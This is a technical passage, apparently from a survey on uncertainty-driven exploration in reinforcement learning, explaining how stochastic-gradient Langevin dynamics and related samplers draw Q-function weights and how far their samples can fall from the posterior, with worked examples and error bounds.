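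Ensembles with only one type of critic explored less well on DeepSea, as did a version that trained the mixed critics independently and used their disagreement directly, without the learned bonus. Separate targets should carry some disagreement back from later states without an extra equation, but the second result suggests that this does not happen reliably in such a small ensemble.

Mixing projections leaves some disagreement even with unlimited data. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 1.3 and ends the episode, and the categorical critic's values are 1 apart. The quantile critic predicts 1.3, while the categorical critic assigns 70 percent to 1 and 30 percent to 2. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.42, whether the agent has tried the action a hundred or a million times. Zanger and colleagues prove an upper bound on this remaining disagreement that is inversely proportional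 to the number of values or quantiles. For one critic of each type, with 51 outputs, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 7.8, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 100.

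## How does SGLD sample the weights of a critic?

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) can get different Q-functions from one network, whereas an ensemble has to train several, because the noise in SGLD's training steps keeps the weights moving. If the noise has the right size and the data and targets stay fixed, the weights spend time in each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

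### The Langevin diffusion

The idea comes from physics. A force pulls a particle in a fluid towards low energy, while collisions with molecules knock it about. If the training loss $L$ plays the part of the energy and the network's weights $\theta$ are the particle's position, the motion follows the Langevin diffusion,

$$d\theta_t = -\nabla L(\theta_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\beta}}\; dB_t.$$

Here $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time $t$ is Gaussian with variance $t$ in every direction. A higher inverse temperature $\beta$ means less noise relative to the gradient term.

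To see where the particle spends its time, imagine a large cloud of such particles with density $p(\theta)$. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density changes:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla \cdot \left( p\,\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla p \right).$$

The term $p\,\nabla L$ accounts for particles sliding downhill, and $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla p$ for particles spreading from crowded regions into empty ones. The density stops changing if the two terms cancel everywhere, which they do for $p \propto \exp(-\beta L)$, because its gradient is $\nabla p = -\beta\, p\, \nabla L$. The normalized $\exp(-\beta L)$ is therefore a stationary distribution of the diffusion. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators* (Chen, Ding and Carin, 2016) points out that this distribution is the posterior when $L$ is the negative log-posterior and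 $\beta = 1$.

For the cloud of particles to reach this distribution from any start, the loss has to rise far from the origin. Otherwise, the weights could drift away forever. Weight decay usually makes the loss rise this way, but it doesn't guarantee fast convergence. If a high ridge separates two regions of low loss, a particle can stay on one side for a very long time.

### From a diffusion to a training step

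A computer has to move in steps of finite size. With a step size $\eta$ and a fresh vector $z_k$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the diffusion becomes Langevin Monte Carlo (LMC):

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k) + \sqrt{\tfrac{2\eta}{\beta}}\; z_k.$$

Without the last term, this is gradient descent. The noise scales with the square root of the step size because the variances of independent noise terms add. The algorithm takes $T/\eta$ steps to cover time $T$, and each step adds noise of variance $2\eta/\beta$, so the total variance is $2T/\beta$ for any step size. If the noise's standard deviation were proportional to $\eta$ instead, the total variance would shrink to zero with the step size, and the algorithm would become plain gradient descent. If the noise did not depend on $\eta$, smaller steps would add more noise in total.

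Making $\eta$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the gradient term a hundredfold but the noise only tenfold, so the noise can be larger than the gradient term in a single small step. Over many steps, the gradient still moves the weights because it keeps pushing them in the same direction, while the noise mostly cancels out.

In *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics*, Ki, Ahn and colleagues (2026) introduce Langevin Q-Learning, which uses the same equation to update the action instead of the weights. This samples actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q)$, but it does not represent uncertainty about $Q$.

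### Choosing the inverse temperature

A value of $\beta$ means nothing until one knows which loss it multiplies. Suppose the critic has $n$ transitions. Under the Gaussian assumption discussed earlier, with noise variance $s^2$ and leaving the prior aside, the posterior is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(y_i - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\right)^2\right).$$

For a sampler to target this distribution, $\beta L$ has to equal the expression after the minus sign. The right $\beta$ then depends on how the programmer wrote the loss:

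| Loss $L$ | Bayesian $\beta$ | With $n$ = 1,000,000 and $s$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | $1/(2s^2)$ | 0.5 |
| Average squared error | $n/(2s^2)$ | 500,000 |
| Half the average squared error | $n/s^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Negative log-likelihood, summed | 1 | 1 |

All four rows describe the same posterior. Deep-learning code usually averages the loss over the minibatch, so the Bayesian $\beta$ must grow in proportion to the amount of data for the target distribution to narrow.

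Dwaracherla and Van Roy (2020), in *Langevin DQN*, convert between the summed-loss and averaged-loss forms by redefining the step size. A step of size $\epsilon$ on the summed loss moves the weights as far as a step of size $\alpha = n\epsilon$ on the averaged loss, and the noise $\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,z$ becomes $\sqrt{2\alpha/n}\,z$. Their loss already contains the factor $1/(2s^2)$, so this corresponds to $\beta = n$. Averaging the loss also means dividing the prior's term by $n$, so the weight decay gets weaker as data accumulates.

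With a step size of 0.001 and $\beta = 500{,}000$, the resulting noise in each weight has a standard deviation of only about 0.00006 per step. The gradient soon undoes this noise in directions where the data strongly constrain the weights, but the noise accumulates in directions where the data barely constrain them, because the gradient there is close to zero. Over thousands of steps, this produces noticeable differences between Q-functions.

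### Minibatches and shrinking steps

LMC needs the gradient over the whole replay buffer at every step. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced SGLD, which replaces this gradient with one computed on a random minibatch and scaled up to the size of the dataset. Their update is the same algorithm with $\beta = 1$, written with half the step size in front of the gradient and noise whose variance equals the full step size.

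A minibatch gradient equals the full-data gradient on average but varies from batch to batch, which adds noise that the formula does not account for. The step multiplies this noise by $\eta$, so its variance is proportional to $\eta^2$, while the variance of the noise SGLD adds deliberately is proportional to $\eta$. When $\eta$ is small enough, the deliberate noise is much larger.

For a critic with one weight, the estimated average payout of a slot machine, one can work out how small "small enough" is. With the average squared error as the loss, a play's gradient has variance $4s^2$, and the mean over a minibatch of $m$ plays has variance $4s^2/m$. The Bayesian temperature gives deliberate noise of variance $4\eta s^2/n$. Therefore

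$$\frac{\text{variance from the minibatch}}{\text{variance added on purpose}} = \frac{4\eta^2 s^2/m}{4\eta s^2/n} = \frac{\eta\, n}{m}.$$

With a million plays and minibatches of 256, the injected noise and the minibatch gradient noise are equal at a step size of about 0.00026, so the sampler needs steps well below that. At a tenth of that size, the weight takes about 20,000 steps to cover 63 percent of the distance from its starting point to the posterior mean. Welling and Teh find the same scaling for models with many parameters, where crossing the posterior takes on the order of $n/m$ steps, or one pass through the dataset.

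Their own recipe starts with large steps and lets them shrink towards zero. Early on, minibatch noise dominates and SGLD behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which quickly finds a region of low loss. Later, the deliberate noise takes over and the algorithm starts to sample, without anybody having to switch it from one mode to the other. The step sizes have to satisfy

$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \eta_t^2 < \infty.$$

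The first condition ensures that the weights can move any distance from where they start. The second keeps the accumulated minibatch noise finite. Older samplers correct for finite steps with an accept-or-reject test, which requires the likelihood of the whole dataset. SGLD omits this test because the share of rejected moves goes to zero as the steps shrink.

Welling and Teh tested SGLD on a model with two parameters and a posterior with two peaks. They used 100 data points, minibatches of a single point and 10,000 passes through the data, or a million steps, and lowered the step size from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples reproduced both peaks accurately, and a plot of the two kinds of noise showed the injected noise overtaking the minibatch gradient noise.

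As the steps shrink, the chain moves more slowly and its later samples become nearly identical. Welling and Teh therefore weight each sample by its step size when they compute averages. They also suggest holding the step size constant once it is small enough. A reinforcement-learning agent generally needs a step size that stays above zero, because its data and targets keep changing and it has to keep learning. In *Langevin Soft Actor-Critic*, Ishfaq, Wang and colleagues (2025) lower the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 and then hold it constant.

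### Preconditioning

SGLD uses the same step size for every weight, which works badly when the loss is steep in some directions and flat in others. Suppose the curvature is 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another. With a step size of 0.01, the gradient takes the first weight to its minimum in a single step. The second moves a ten-thousandth of the way to its minimum per step and needs 10,000 steps to lose most of the influence of its starting point. A larger step size would speed up the second weight but make the first overshoot, and above 0.02 the first would diverge.

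Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size through a matrix $G$, usually a diagonal one:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, G\,\nabla L(\theta_k) + \sqrt{\tfrac{2\eta}{\beta}}\; G^{1/2} z_k.$$

$G$ multiplies the gradient and $\sqrt{G}$ multiplies the noise, for the same reason that the noise scales with $\sqrt\eta$. The flow in the Fokker–Planck equation then becomes $G\,(p\,\nabla L + \tfrac1\beta \nabla p)$, which is still zero for the same density. A constant $G$ therefore changes the speed of the sampler but not its target distribution. Scaling up only the gradient tenfold in a flat direction would make the variance in that direction ten times too small.

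When $G$ depends on the weights, a correct sampler needs one more term. A particle lingers where its random steps are small, whatever the loss there, and the drift has to compensate by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Gamma_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \frac{\partial G_{ij}(\theta)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

which pushes the weights towards regions where $G$ is larger.

In *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) take $G$ from the optimizer RMSprop. They keep a running average $V$ of each weight's squared gradient and set $G = 1/(\lambda_0 + \sqrt{V})$, where $\lambda_0$ is a small constant, so weights with small gradients take large steps. On a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 0.16 and 1, and 200,000 samples per run, this method estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD, particularly at large step sizes.

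Li and colleagues leave out $\Gamma$ for speed. They bound the extra error by a multiple of $(1-\alpha)^2/\alpha^3$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on past gradients in the running average. With their default of $\alpha = 0.99$, that is about 0.0001 times an unknown constant. The factor $1-\alpha$ reflects how little one new gradient changes $V$. But $V$ also contains the hundred or so gradients before it, and if the critic's weights barely move over those steps, those gradients also depend on the current weights. $\Gamma$ may then matter more than the bound suggests.

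### Adding Adam's drift

Most deep agents train with Adam, an optimizer that combines RMSprop's scaling with momentum. Adding Langevin noise to the gradient before passing it to Adam gives the wrong noise, because Adam averages the noise over several steps and multiplies it by the preconditioner $G$, where a correct sampler would use $G^{1/2}$. Dwaracherla and Van Roy note that Adam "could not be used in a straightforward manner" and build a preconditioned sampler around it instead.

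Kim, Song and Liang (2020), in *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts*, take another route, which most later Langevin critics follow. Their Adam version, here called aSGLD, keeps SGLD's gradient and noise as they are and adds Adam's direction as an extra push. If $g_k$ is the minibatch gradient, the algorithm maintains two running averages,

$$m_k = \alpha_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_1)\, g_k, \qquad v_k = \alpha_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_2)\, g_k^2,$$

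and updates the weights by

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\left(g_k + a\,\frac{m_{k-1}}{\sqrt{v_{k-1}+\delta}}\right) + \sqrt{\tfrac{2\eta}{\beta}}\; z_k.$$

Vector operations apply to each weight separately, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The bias factor $a$ sets the strength of the push. Typical values are 0.9 for $\alpha_1$ and 0.99 or 0.999 for $\alpha_2$.

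The fraction is close to 1 in size when a weight's gradient has kept the same sign and magnitude for a while, even if that magnitude is small. On a plateau with a steady gradient of 0.001, a bias factor of 0.1 adds a push of about 0.1, a hundred times the gradient. Where the gradient keeps changing sign, its values largely cancel in $m$ and the push is weak. The bias therefore helps the weights leave plateaus and travel along narrow valleys in the loss.

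Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a two-parameter regression problem whose loss has many long, narrow ravines. They simulated five datasets of 10,000 points and averaged 20,000 samples for each. SGLD, preconditioned SGLD and a sampler with momentum never converged to the true parameters. The Adam version converged on four datasets, and a simpler version that adds $a\,m$ without the denominator converged on all five. The experiment is good evidence that the push helps the sampler find the right region, but it does not test whether the samples have the right spread within that region.

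There is reason to doubt that the samples follow the target distribution. The push adds drift without adding noise, which makes the samples cluster too tightly near a minimum, as a preconditioner that scales only the gradient does. Kim and colleagues report an accurate covariance on a correlated two-dimensional Gaussian with $a = 0.1$, but the gradients there have a typical size of 2.5, so the push strengthens the drift by only about 4 percent. In a critic with much smaller gradients, the same $a$ would change the target far more. Their convergence theorem doesn't rule out this error, because the proof shows only that the added bias stays bounded, and a bounded bias may not average out.

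### Momentum with matching friction

Underdamped Langevin dynamics also uses momentum, but it balances the momentum with noise, so the target stays the same. Each weight gets a velocity $P$, and the noise acts on the velocity instead of the weight:

$$d\theta_t = P_t\,dt, \qquad dP_t = -\nabla L(\theta_t)\,dt - c\,P_t\,dt + \sqrt{\tfrac{2c}{\beta}}\; dB_t.$$

The friction coefficient $c$ appears in both the friction and noise terms because the noise must replace, on average, the energy that friction removes. The stationary density of $\theta$ and $P$ is proportional to $\exp(-\beta L(\theta) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|P\|^2)$, so the density of $\theta$ alone is proportional to $\exp(-\beta L(\theta))$, as before.

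This helps because the weights keep their direction for a while. A random walk needs about 10,000 steps to travel 100 step lengths, while steady motion in one direction needs 100. If friction is very high, the velocity dies out at once and the random walk returns. If friction is very low, the weights swing back and forth at nearly constant energy and take a long time to reach regions of higher or lower loss.

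Ishfaq, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling*, use this sampler for Q-functions. A simple discretization with step size $\eta$ is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta P_k, \qquad P_{k+1} = (1 - c\,\eta) P_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k) + \sqrt{\tfrac{2c\,\eta}{\beta}}\; z_k.$$

In their deep agents, they also add the Adam-style term from aSGLD to the gradient, so balancing friction and noise no longer guarantees that the weights are sampled from the target distribution.

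Minibatch noise also upsets the balance, because it adds energy that the friction was not set to remove. Some samplers correct for this with a thermostat that adjusts the friction. *Bridging the Gap between Stochastic Gradient MCMC and Stochastic Optimization* (Chen, Carlson et al., 2016) builds on a version in which each weight has its own friction, which rises when the weight's squared velocity exceeds $1/\beta$ and falls when it is lower. Its method then raises $\beta$ gradually towards infinity, which turns the sampler into an optimizer.

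### Chains at several temperatures

None of these changes helps much when high ridges separate the good regions. If a ridge is higher than the valley floor by $\Delta$, the density on top of it is lower by a factor of $\exp(\beta\Delta)$. With $\Delta = 1$, this factor is about 22,000 at $\beta = 10$ but only about 7 at $\beta = 2$. A chain with a low $\beta$ crosses ridges easily but samples too broad a distribution.

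Parallel tempering runs several chains at different temperatures and lets them trade places. From time to time, the algorithm proposes to swap the weights of chains $i$ and $j$ and accepts with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left[(\beta_i - \beta_j)\left(L(\theta_i) - L(\theta_j)\right)\right]\right\}.$$

The exponential is the ratio of the joint density of the two chains after the swap to the density before it, so swapping by this rule leaves each chain's target distribution unchanged. If the hot chain has a lower loss than the cold one, the swap is always accepted. If the cold chain has $\beta = 10$ and a loss of 1.0, and the hot one has $\beta = 5$ and a loss of 1.2, the swap is accepted with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent. The coldest chain supplies the posterior samples, and the swaps let it reach low-loss regions it would rarely find alone. The rule requires the loss over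 the whole dataset, which takes a lot of computation for a critic with a large replay buffer.

Langevin Soft Actor-Critic uses a simplified version in which all chains have the same temperature and never swap. Swapping would make no difference, because with equal temperatures it only relabels the chains. The result is an ensemble of independent chains that start with different weights and train with noise. The chains can still cover several valleys if they start near different ones, but they have no hot chain to help them cross a ridge.

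### One critic update and its uses

With the averaged loss, a single SGLD update of a critic looks like this:

```
given: weights θ, target weights θ⁻, replay buffer,
       step size η, inverse temperature β, prior precision λ

draw a minibatch of transitions (s, a, r, s')
y ← r + γ · max over a' of Q(s', a'; θ⁻)       for each transition
g ← gradient of the mean of (y − Q(s, a; θ))²  + (λ/β) · θ
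z ← independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per weight
θ ← θ − η · g + sqrt(2η/β) · z
```

For aSGLD, the last line also subtracts $\eta$ times the Adam-style term, and the program then updates $m$ and $v$. Each update takes almost the same amount of compute as an ordinary DQN update. The target weights $\theta^-$ are an earlier position in the same chain, so the targets vary with the sampled weights, much as they do in an ensemble where each member has its own target.

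The agent can explore by Thompson sampling, using its current weights as the draw. In Langevin DQN, it makes a fixed number of updates between episodes, then takes the action with the highest Q-value at every step until the episode ends. *Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach in an algorithm that keeps separate weights for each step of the episode. Like RLSVI, the algorithm builds its targets from its own draws, but it starts each chain from the previous episode's weights. This saves computation but makes successive draws similar. If the chain moves slowly, the agent may act on nearly the same Q-function for many episodes in a row.

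An actor-critic agent cannot directly pick the best action under a sampled critic, because finding that action requires training the actor. Langevin Soft Actor-Critic picks one of its chains at random for each actor update and trains the actor on that chain's critic. Because the critic keeps changing, the resulting policy probably suits the average of the critics better than it suits any one of them. This differs considerably from following one sampled critic for a whole episode.

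The mean of many sampled Q-values estimates the posterior mean, and a cautious agent would subtract their standard deviation from it. The draws have to be far enough apart to be informative. If the correlation between successive Q-values is 0.99 and decays geometrically with the number of steps between them, 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 50 independent draws. Li and colleagues discard the early part of a run and, in their neural-network experiments, keep only every hundredth sample after that. This reduces the number of networks they have to store and loses little information.

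## How far can the samples be from the posterior?

Ishfaq and colleagues write that noisy gradient descent can learn the "exact posterior distribution of the Q function". For a fixed loss and exact gradients, this is true in the limit of infinitely small steps and infinitely long runs. A real agent takes a limited number of steps of finite size, and its gradients are noisy and sometimes biased. For a critic with one weight, we can calculate exactly how much error comes from the step size, the length of the run, and the noise and bias in the gradients. For larger critics, theorists have proved bounds on the error, but critics trained on Bellman targets often violate the assumptions behind them.

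### One weight, solved exactly

Suppose the loss is a simple bowl, $\tfrac{C}{2}(\theta-\mu)^2$, with curvature $C$ and its lowest point at $\mu$. The target distribution is then a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $1/(\beta C)$. The minibatch gradient is $C(\theta-\mu)+\xi$, where the error $\xi$ averages to zero and has variance $G$. If $e_k = \theta_k - \mu$ is the weight's distance from the bottom of the bowl, an SGLD step gives

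$$e_{k+1} = (1-\eta C)\,e_k - \eta\,\xi_k + \sqrt{\tfrac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;z_k.$$

The terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. Once the chain has settled down, the variance $V$ is the same before and after a step:

$$V = (1-\eta C)^2\,V + \eta^2 G + \frac{2\eta}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{\tfrac{1}{\beta} + \tfrac{\eta G}{2}}{C\left(1-\tfrac{\eta C}{2}\right)}.$$

With $C = \beta = 1$, the true variance is 1. At a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, the sampler's variance is 1.05 if the gradients are exact, and about 6.3 if $G = 100$. The standard deviation is then 2.5 times its true value, and nearly all of the excess comes from the minibatches. To bring the variance back within 5 percent of its true value, the step size would have to fall to about 0.001. The chain would then need about 700 steps to halve the effect of its starting point, instead of 7.

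Now suppose that the gradient error doesn't average to zero but has a constant part $b$. Taking the mean of both sides of the update gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e] = (1-\eta C)\,\mathbb{E}[e] - \eta b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[e] = -\frac{b}{C}.$$

The step size cancels. The samples are off by $b/C$ however small the steps are and however long the chain runs.

Whether this matters depends on how narrow the posterior is. In the slot-machine example with a million plays and payout noise of 1, the average squared error has a curvature of 2 and the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.001. A gradient error of 0.01 therefore moves the samples by 0.005, or five posterior standard deviations. That error may be small enough to ignore when estimating the payout, but it makes the reported uncertainty meaningless.

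### Averages over a long run

An agent usually needs only averages over the distribution of its weights, such as the mean of an action's Q-value and the mean of its square, which together give the Q-value's standard deviation. Chen and colleagues bound the error of such averages for a broad family of samplers, including SGLD, in their paper on high-order integrators.

Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, $\bar\phi$ its true posterior average, and $\hat\phi$ its average over $L$ steps of size $h$. (In this part, $L$ counts steps, and the sampler works on the full negative log-posterior with $\beta = 1$.) SGLD uses a first-order integrator, which means that one step of size $h$ differs from the exact diffusion by an error of order $h^2$. For such a method,

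$$\left|\mathbb{E}\hat\phi - \bar\phi\right| = O\left(\frac{1}{Lh} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|\mathbb{E}\,\Delta V_l\right\| + h\right),$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left(\hat\phi - \bar\phi\right)^2 = O\left(\frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\left\|\Delta V_l\right\|^2 + \frac{1}{Lh} + h^2\right).$$

The symbol $\Delta V_l$ stands for the effect of the gradient error at step $l$.

The proof uses a helper function $\psi$ that solves the Poisson equation, $\mathcal{L}\psi = \phi - \bar\phi$, where $\mathcal{L}\psi(\theta)$ is the average rate at which $\psi$ changes as the diffusion passes through $\theta$. Summing the changes in $\psi$ over a run therefore sums the deviations of $\phi$ from its posterior average. The intermediate values of $\psi$ cancel, leaving only the difference between its final and initial values. Dividing this difference by the total time $Lh$ gives the first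 term of the bias bound, which is the influence of the starting point. The other two terms arise because gradient bias and finite steps make $\psi$ change at slightly the wrong rate.

For the one-weight bowl with $\mu = 0$ and $\phi(\theta) = \theta$, the solution is $\psi = -\theta/C$. Inserting a constant gradient error $b$ gives a bias of $-b/C$, as before. The example also shows that the constants hidden by the $O$ notation grow in directions that the data barely constrain, because $\psi$ is large when the curvature is small.

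The first term in the bound on the mean squared error is the gradient variance divided by the number of steps, since independent errors average out. The term $1/(Lh)$ appears because successive samples are correlated, so $L$ steps yield only on the order of $Lh$ independent draws. The last term is the square of the bias from the finite step size.

Larger steps cover more ground but follow the diffusion less accurately. With unbiased gradients and all constants set to 1, the bias bound is $1/(Lh) + h$. Its derivative is zero at $h = L^{-1/2}$, where the bound equals $2L^{-1/2}$. For the mean squared error, minimizing $1/(Lh) + h^2$ gives $h = (2L)^{-1/3}$ and an error of about $1.9\,L^{-2/3}$. A run of a million steps then gives:

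| Quantity to minimize | Best step size | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Mean squared error | 0.008 | 0.00019 (root: 0.014) |

A million independent draws would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.001. Halving the error takes four times as many independent draws but eight times as many Langevin steps.

The result for the one-weight bowl with $C = \beta = 1$ and exact gradients agrees well with the first row. If the chain starts two standard deviations from the mean and takes a million steps of size 0.001, the average of $\theta^2$ is too high by 0.002. The starting point causes three quarters of this error and the finite step size causes the rest.

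*High-Order Stochastic Gradient Thermostats for Bayesian Learning of Deep Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows the same trade-off on a one-dimensional target with two valleys. The paper plots the first 100,000 samples from a sampler with momentum and a first-order integrator. With steps of 0.001, the sampler had not explored the whole range, and with steps of 0.2, it concentrated too heavily on the main peak.

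A second-order integrator replaces $h$ in the bias bound with $h^2$, which allows larger steps. The best bias then falls as $L^{-2/3}$ and the best mean squared error as $L^{-4/5}$. Chen and colleagues build such an integrator for samplers with momentum by splitting each step into parts that can be solved exactly, but their method can't easily be applied to SGLD. On a Gaussian model with 1,000 data points and minibatches of 10, the splitting integrator had a smaller bias than the first-order version of the same sampler, which diverged when the steps were large.

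Chen and colleagues also conclude that the order of the integrator, not minibatch noise, determines how far the long-run distribution is from the posterior. This is true of the power of $h$ in the error, but the constant multiplying it can depend heavily on the noise. In the one-weight example, raising $G$ from 0 to 100 multiplied the error in the variance by about 100.

The bounds also require the following:

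- The loss is fixed, so that there is one posterior average to converge to.
- The diffusion is ergodic, meaning that it forgets its start and its long-run averages equal averages over the target distribution.
- The Poisson equation has a smooth solution, and its first three derivatives do not grow too fast along the run.
- For the bound on the mean squared error, the gradients are unbiased.

Chen and colleagues say that the smoothness condition seems to hold in many applications, but that each model would need its own proof.

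### Bounds for a single bowl

Theorists can prove more when the target is strongly log-concave, meaning that its negative log-density is shaped like one bowl, with a curvature between $C_{\min} > 0$ and $C_{\max}$ everywhere. Dalalyan (2014), in *Theoretical guarantees for approximate sampling from smooth and log-concave densities*, proved error bounds for runs of finite length. Durmus and Moulines then showed that the chain does not need a good starting point, and extended the results to the 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$, the root-mean-square distance between samples from two distributions when they are paired to make that distance as small as possible.

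Dalalyan and Karagulyan (2017), in *User-friendly guarantees for the Langevin Monte Carlo with inaccurate gradient*, give a simplified version. If $\nu_K$ is the distribution of the weights after $K$ steps, $\pi$ is the target and $d$ is the number of weights, then for steps up to $2/(C_{\min}+C_{\max})$,

$$W_2(\nu_K,\pi) \le (1 - C_{\min}h)^K\, W_2(\nu_0,\pi) + 1.65\,\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\min}}\sqrt{h\,d}.$$

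The first term is again the influence of the starting point, which now fades exponentially. The second is the cost of finite steps.

Suppose we start at the bottom of the bowl and want an error of at most a tenth of $\sqrt{d/C_{\min}}$, the largest overall width the target can have. The formula then gives about $3{,}300\,(C_{\max}/C_{\min})^2$ steps, whatever the number of weights. For a round bowl, that is 3,300 steps. If the curvature ranges from 0.01 to 100, as in the earlier example of preconditioning, this worst-case figure is 330 billion. If the target were exactly Gaussian, about 300,000 steps would be enough by the one-weight formula. Theorists are still improving such results, most recently in *Improved Guarantees for Langevin Monte Carlo with Average Smoothness* (2026).

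Dalalyan and Karagulyan also allow for inaccurate gradients. If the root-mean-square bias per weight is at most $\delta$, the bound grows by $\delta\sqrt{d}/C_{\min}$. For one weight, this term is the shift $b/C$ from the exact calculation, so no sharper analysis could remove it.

Minibatch noise is harder to control. Dalalyan and Karagulyan claimed in an early version of their paper that using minibatches does not change the order of the error, but they later withdrew the claim and said that their theorem gives no interesting result for SGLD. This is because the curvature of the full log-posterior grows in proportion to the number of data points $n$, while the variance of the scaled-up minibatch gradient grows as $n^2$.

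### When SGLD behaves like gradient descent

Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, worked out what this means for SGLD with a constant step size. They considered the usual practice of making the step on the summed loss proportional to $1/n$, which is equivalent to a fixed step $\eta$ on the averaged loss. As $n$ grows, the posterior gets narrower, but the distribution of SGLD's weights does not, and instead approaches the distribution that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces without added noise.

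The slot machine shows why. With minibatches of $m$ plays and payout noise $s$, the one-weight formula becomes

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\eta}\left(\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{\eta\,s^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the noise that SGLD adds on purpose. It equals the posterior variance and shrinks as plays accumulate. The second comes from the minibatches and does not depend on $n$. With $s = 1$, $m = 256$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the standard deviations are:

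| Plays | Posterior | SGLD | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.0020 |
| 1 million | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

SGLD's samples match the posterior almost exactly at 10,000 plays. At a million plays, their spread is more than twice the posterior's, and the added noise makes little difference.

Brosse and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated classification problem with two weights and up to 100,000 data points. As they added data, the average of the samples from full-gradient Langevin Monte Carlo approached the best-fitting weights at a rate of $1/n$, while the averages for SGLD and SGD stopped improving. On a real forest-cover dataset, SGLD and SGD gave very similar predictions when $n$ was large. However, the textbook *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) reports that SGLD has predicted better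 than SGD in other experiments, because averaging over samples accounts for some of the uncertainty in the weights.

One remedy is to use much smaller steps or much larger minibatches, either of which makes the computation proportional to $n$. A cheaper one is to reduce the minibatch noise with control variates. The programmer first finds weights $\hat\theta$ near the bottom of the bowl and computes the full gradient there once. From then on, the sampler uses the minibatch only to estimate how the gradient *differs* from the one at $\hat\theta$:

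$$g(\theta) = \nabla F(\hat\theta) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in\text{minibatch}}\left[\nabla f_i(\theta) - \nabla f_i(\hat\theta)\right],$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on data point $i$ and $F$ is the average loss. For the slot machine, each difference in the bracket is $2(\theta-\hat\theta)$, whichever plays are in the minibatch, so the minibatch noise disappears completely. In more complicated models it shrinks as $\theta$ gets closer to $\hat\theta$.

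Brosse and colleagues prove that SGLD with this correction approaches the posterior as data accumulates, about as accurately as Langevin Monte Carlo with full gradients. *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (2022) likewise finds that minibatch noise does not affect the large-sample limit. According to the review *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019), the computation needed for an effectively independent sample no longer grows with $n$, excluding the initial search for $\hat\theta$, but far from $\hat\theta$ the corrected gradient can be much noisier than the ordinary one.

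This method would be hard to apply to a critic. With a buffer of a million transitions and minibatches of 256, computing the full gradient at $\hat\theta$ takes about as much computation as 3,900 ordinary updates. The gradient is also out of date as soon as the Bellman targets change. In the slot-machine example, a sampler with an old full gradient would keep sampling around the old target. Reducing gradient noise this way would therefore bias the gradient, and smaller steps cannot remove that bias.

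### Losses with several valleys

A neural network's loss is not a single bowl. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved a bound that allows any number of valleys. In place of convexity they assume that the loss is dissipative, which means that far from the origin the gradient always pulls the weights back. They also assume that gradients change smoothly with the weights, and that minibatch gradients are unbiased with limited noise. Leaving out logarithmic factors and some constants, their bound after $k$ steps is

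$$W_2(\mu_k,\pi) \lesssim (\beta+d)\left(\delta^{1/4}+\eta^{1/4}\right)k\eta \;+\; \frac{\beta+d}{\sqrt{\lambda_*}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{c\,\lambda_*\,k\eta}{\beta(\beta+d)}\right),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the distribution of the weights, $\delta$ now measures the minibatch noise and $c$ is a constant.

The first term grows with the total time $k\eta$, because errors accumulate as the sampler drifts from the exact diffusion. The second decays with time, as the diffusion's starting point matters less. To make the sum small, one first chooses a long enough time and then a small enough step size. This takes a lot of computation because of the powers of one quarter. An accuracy parameter of 0.1 requires steps below about 0.0000036, and Raginsky and colleagues suggest minibatches of at least $1/\eta$, or about 280,000 transitions.

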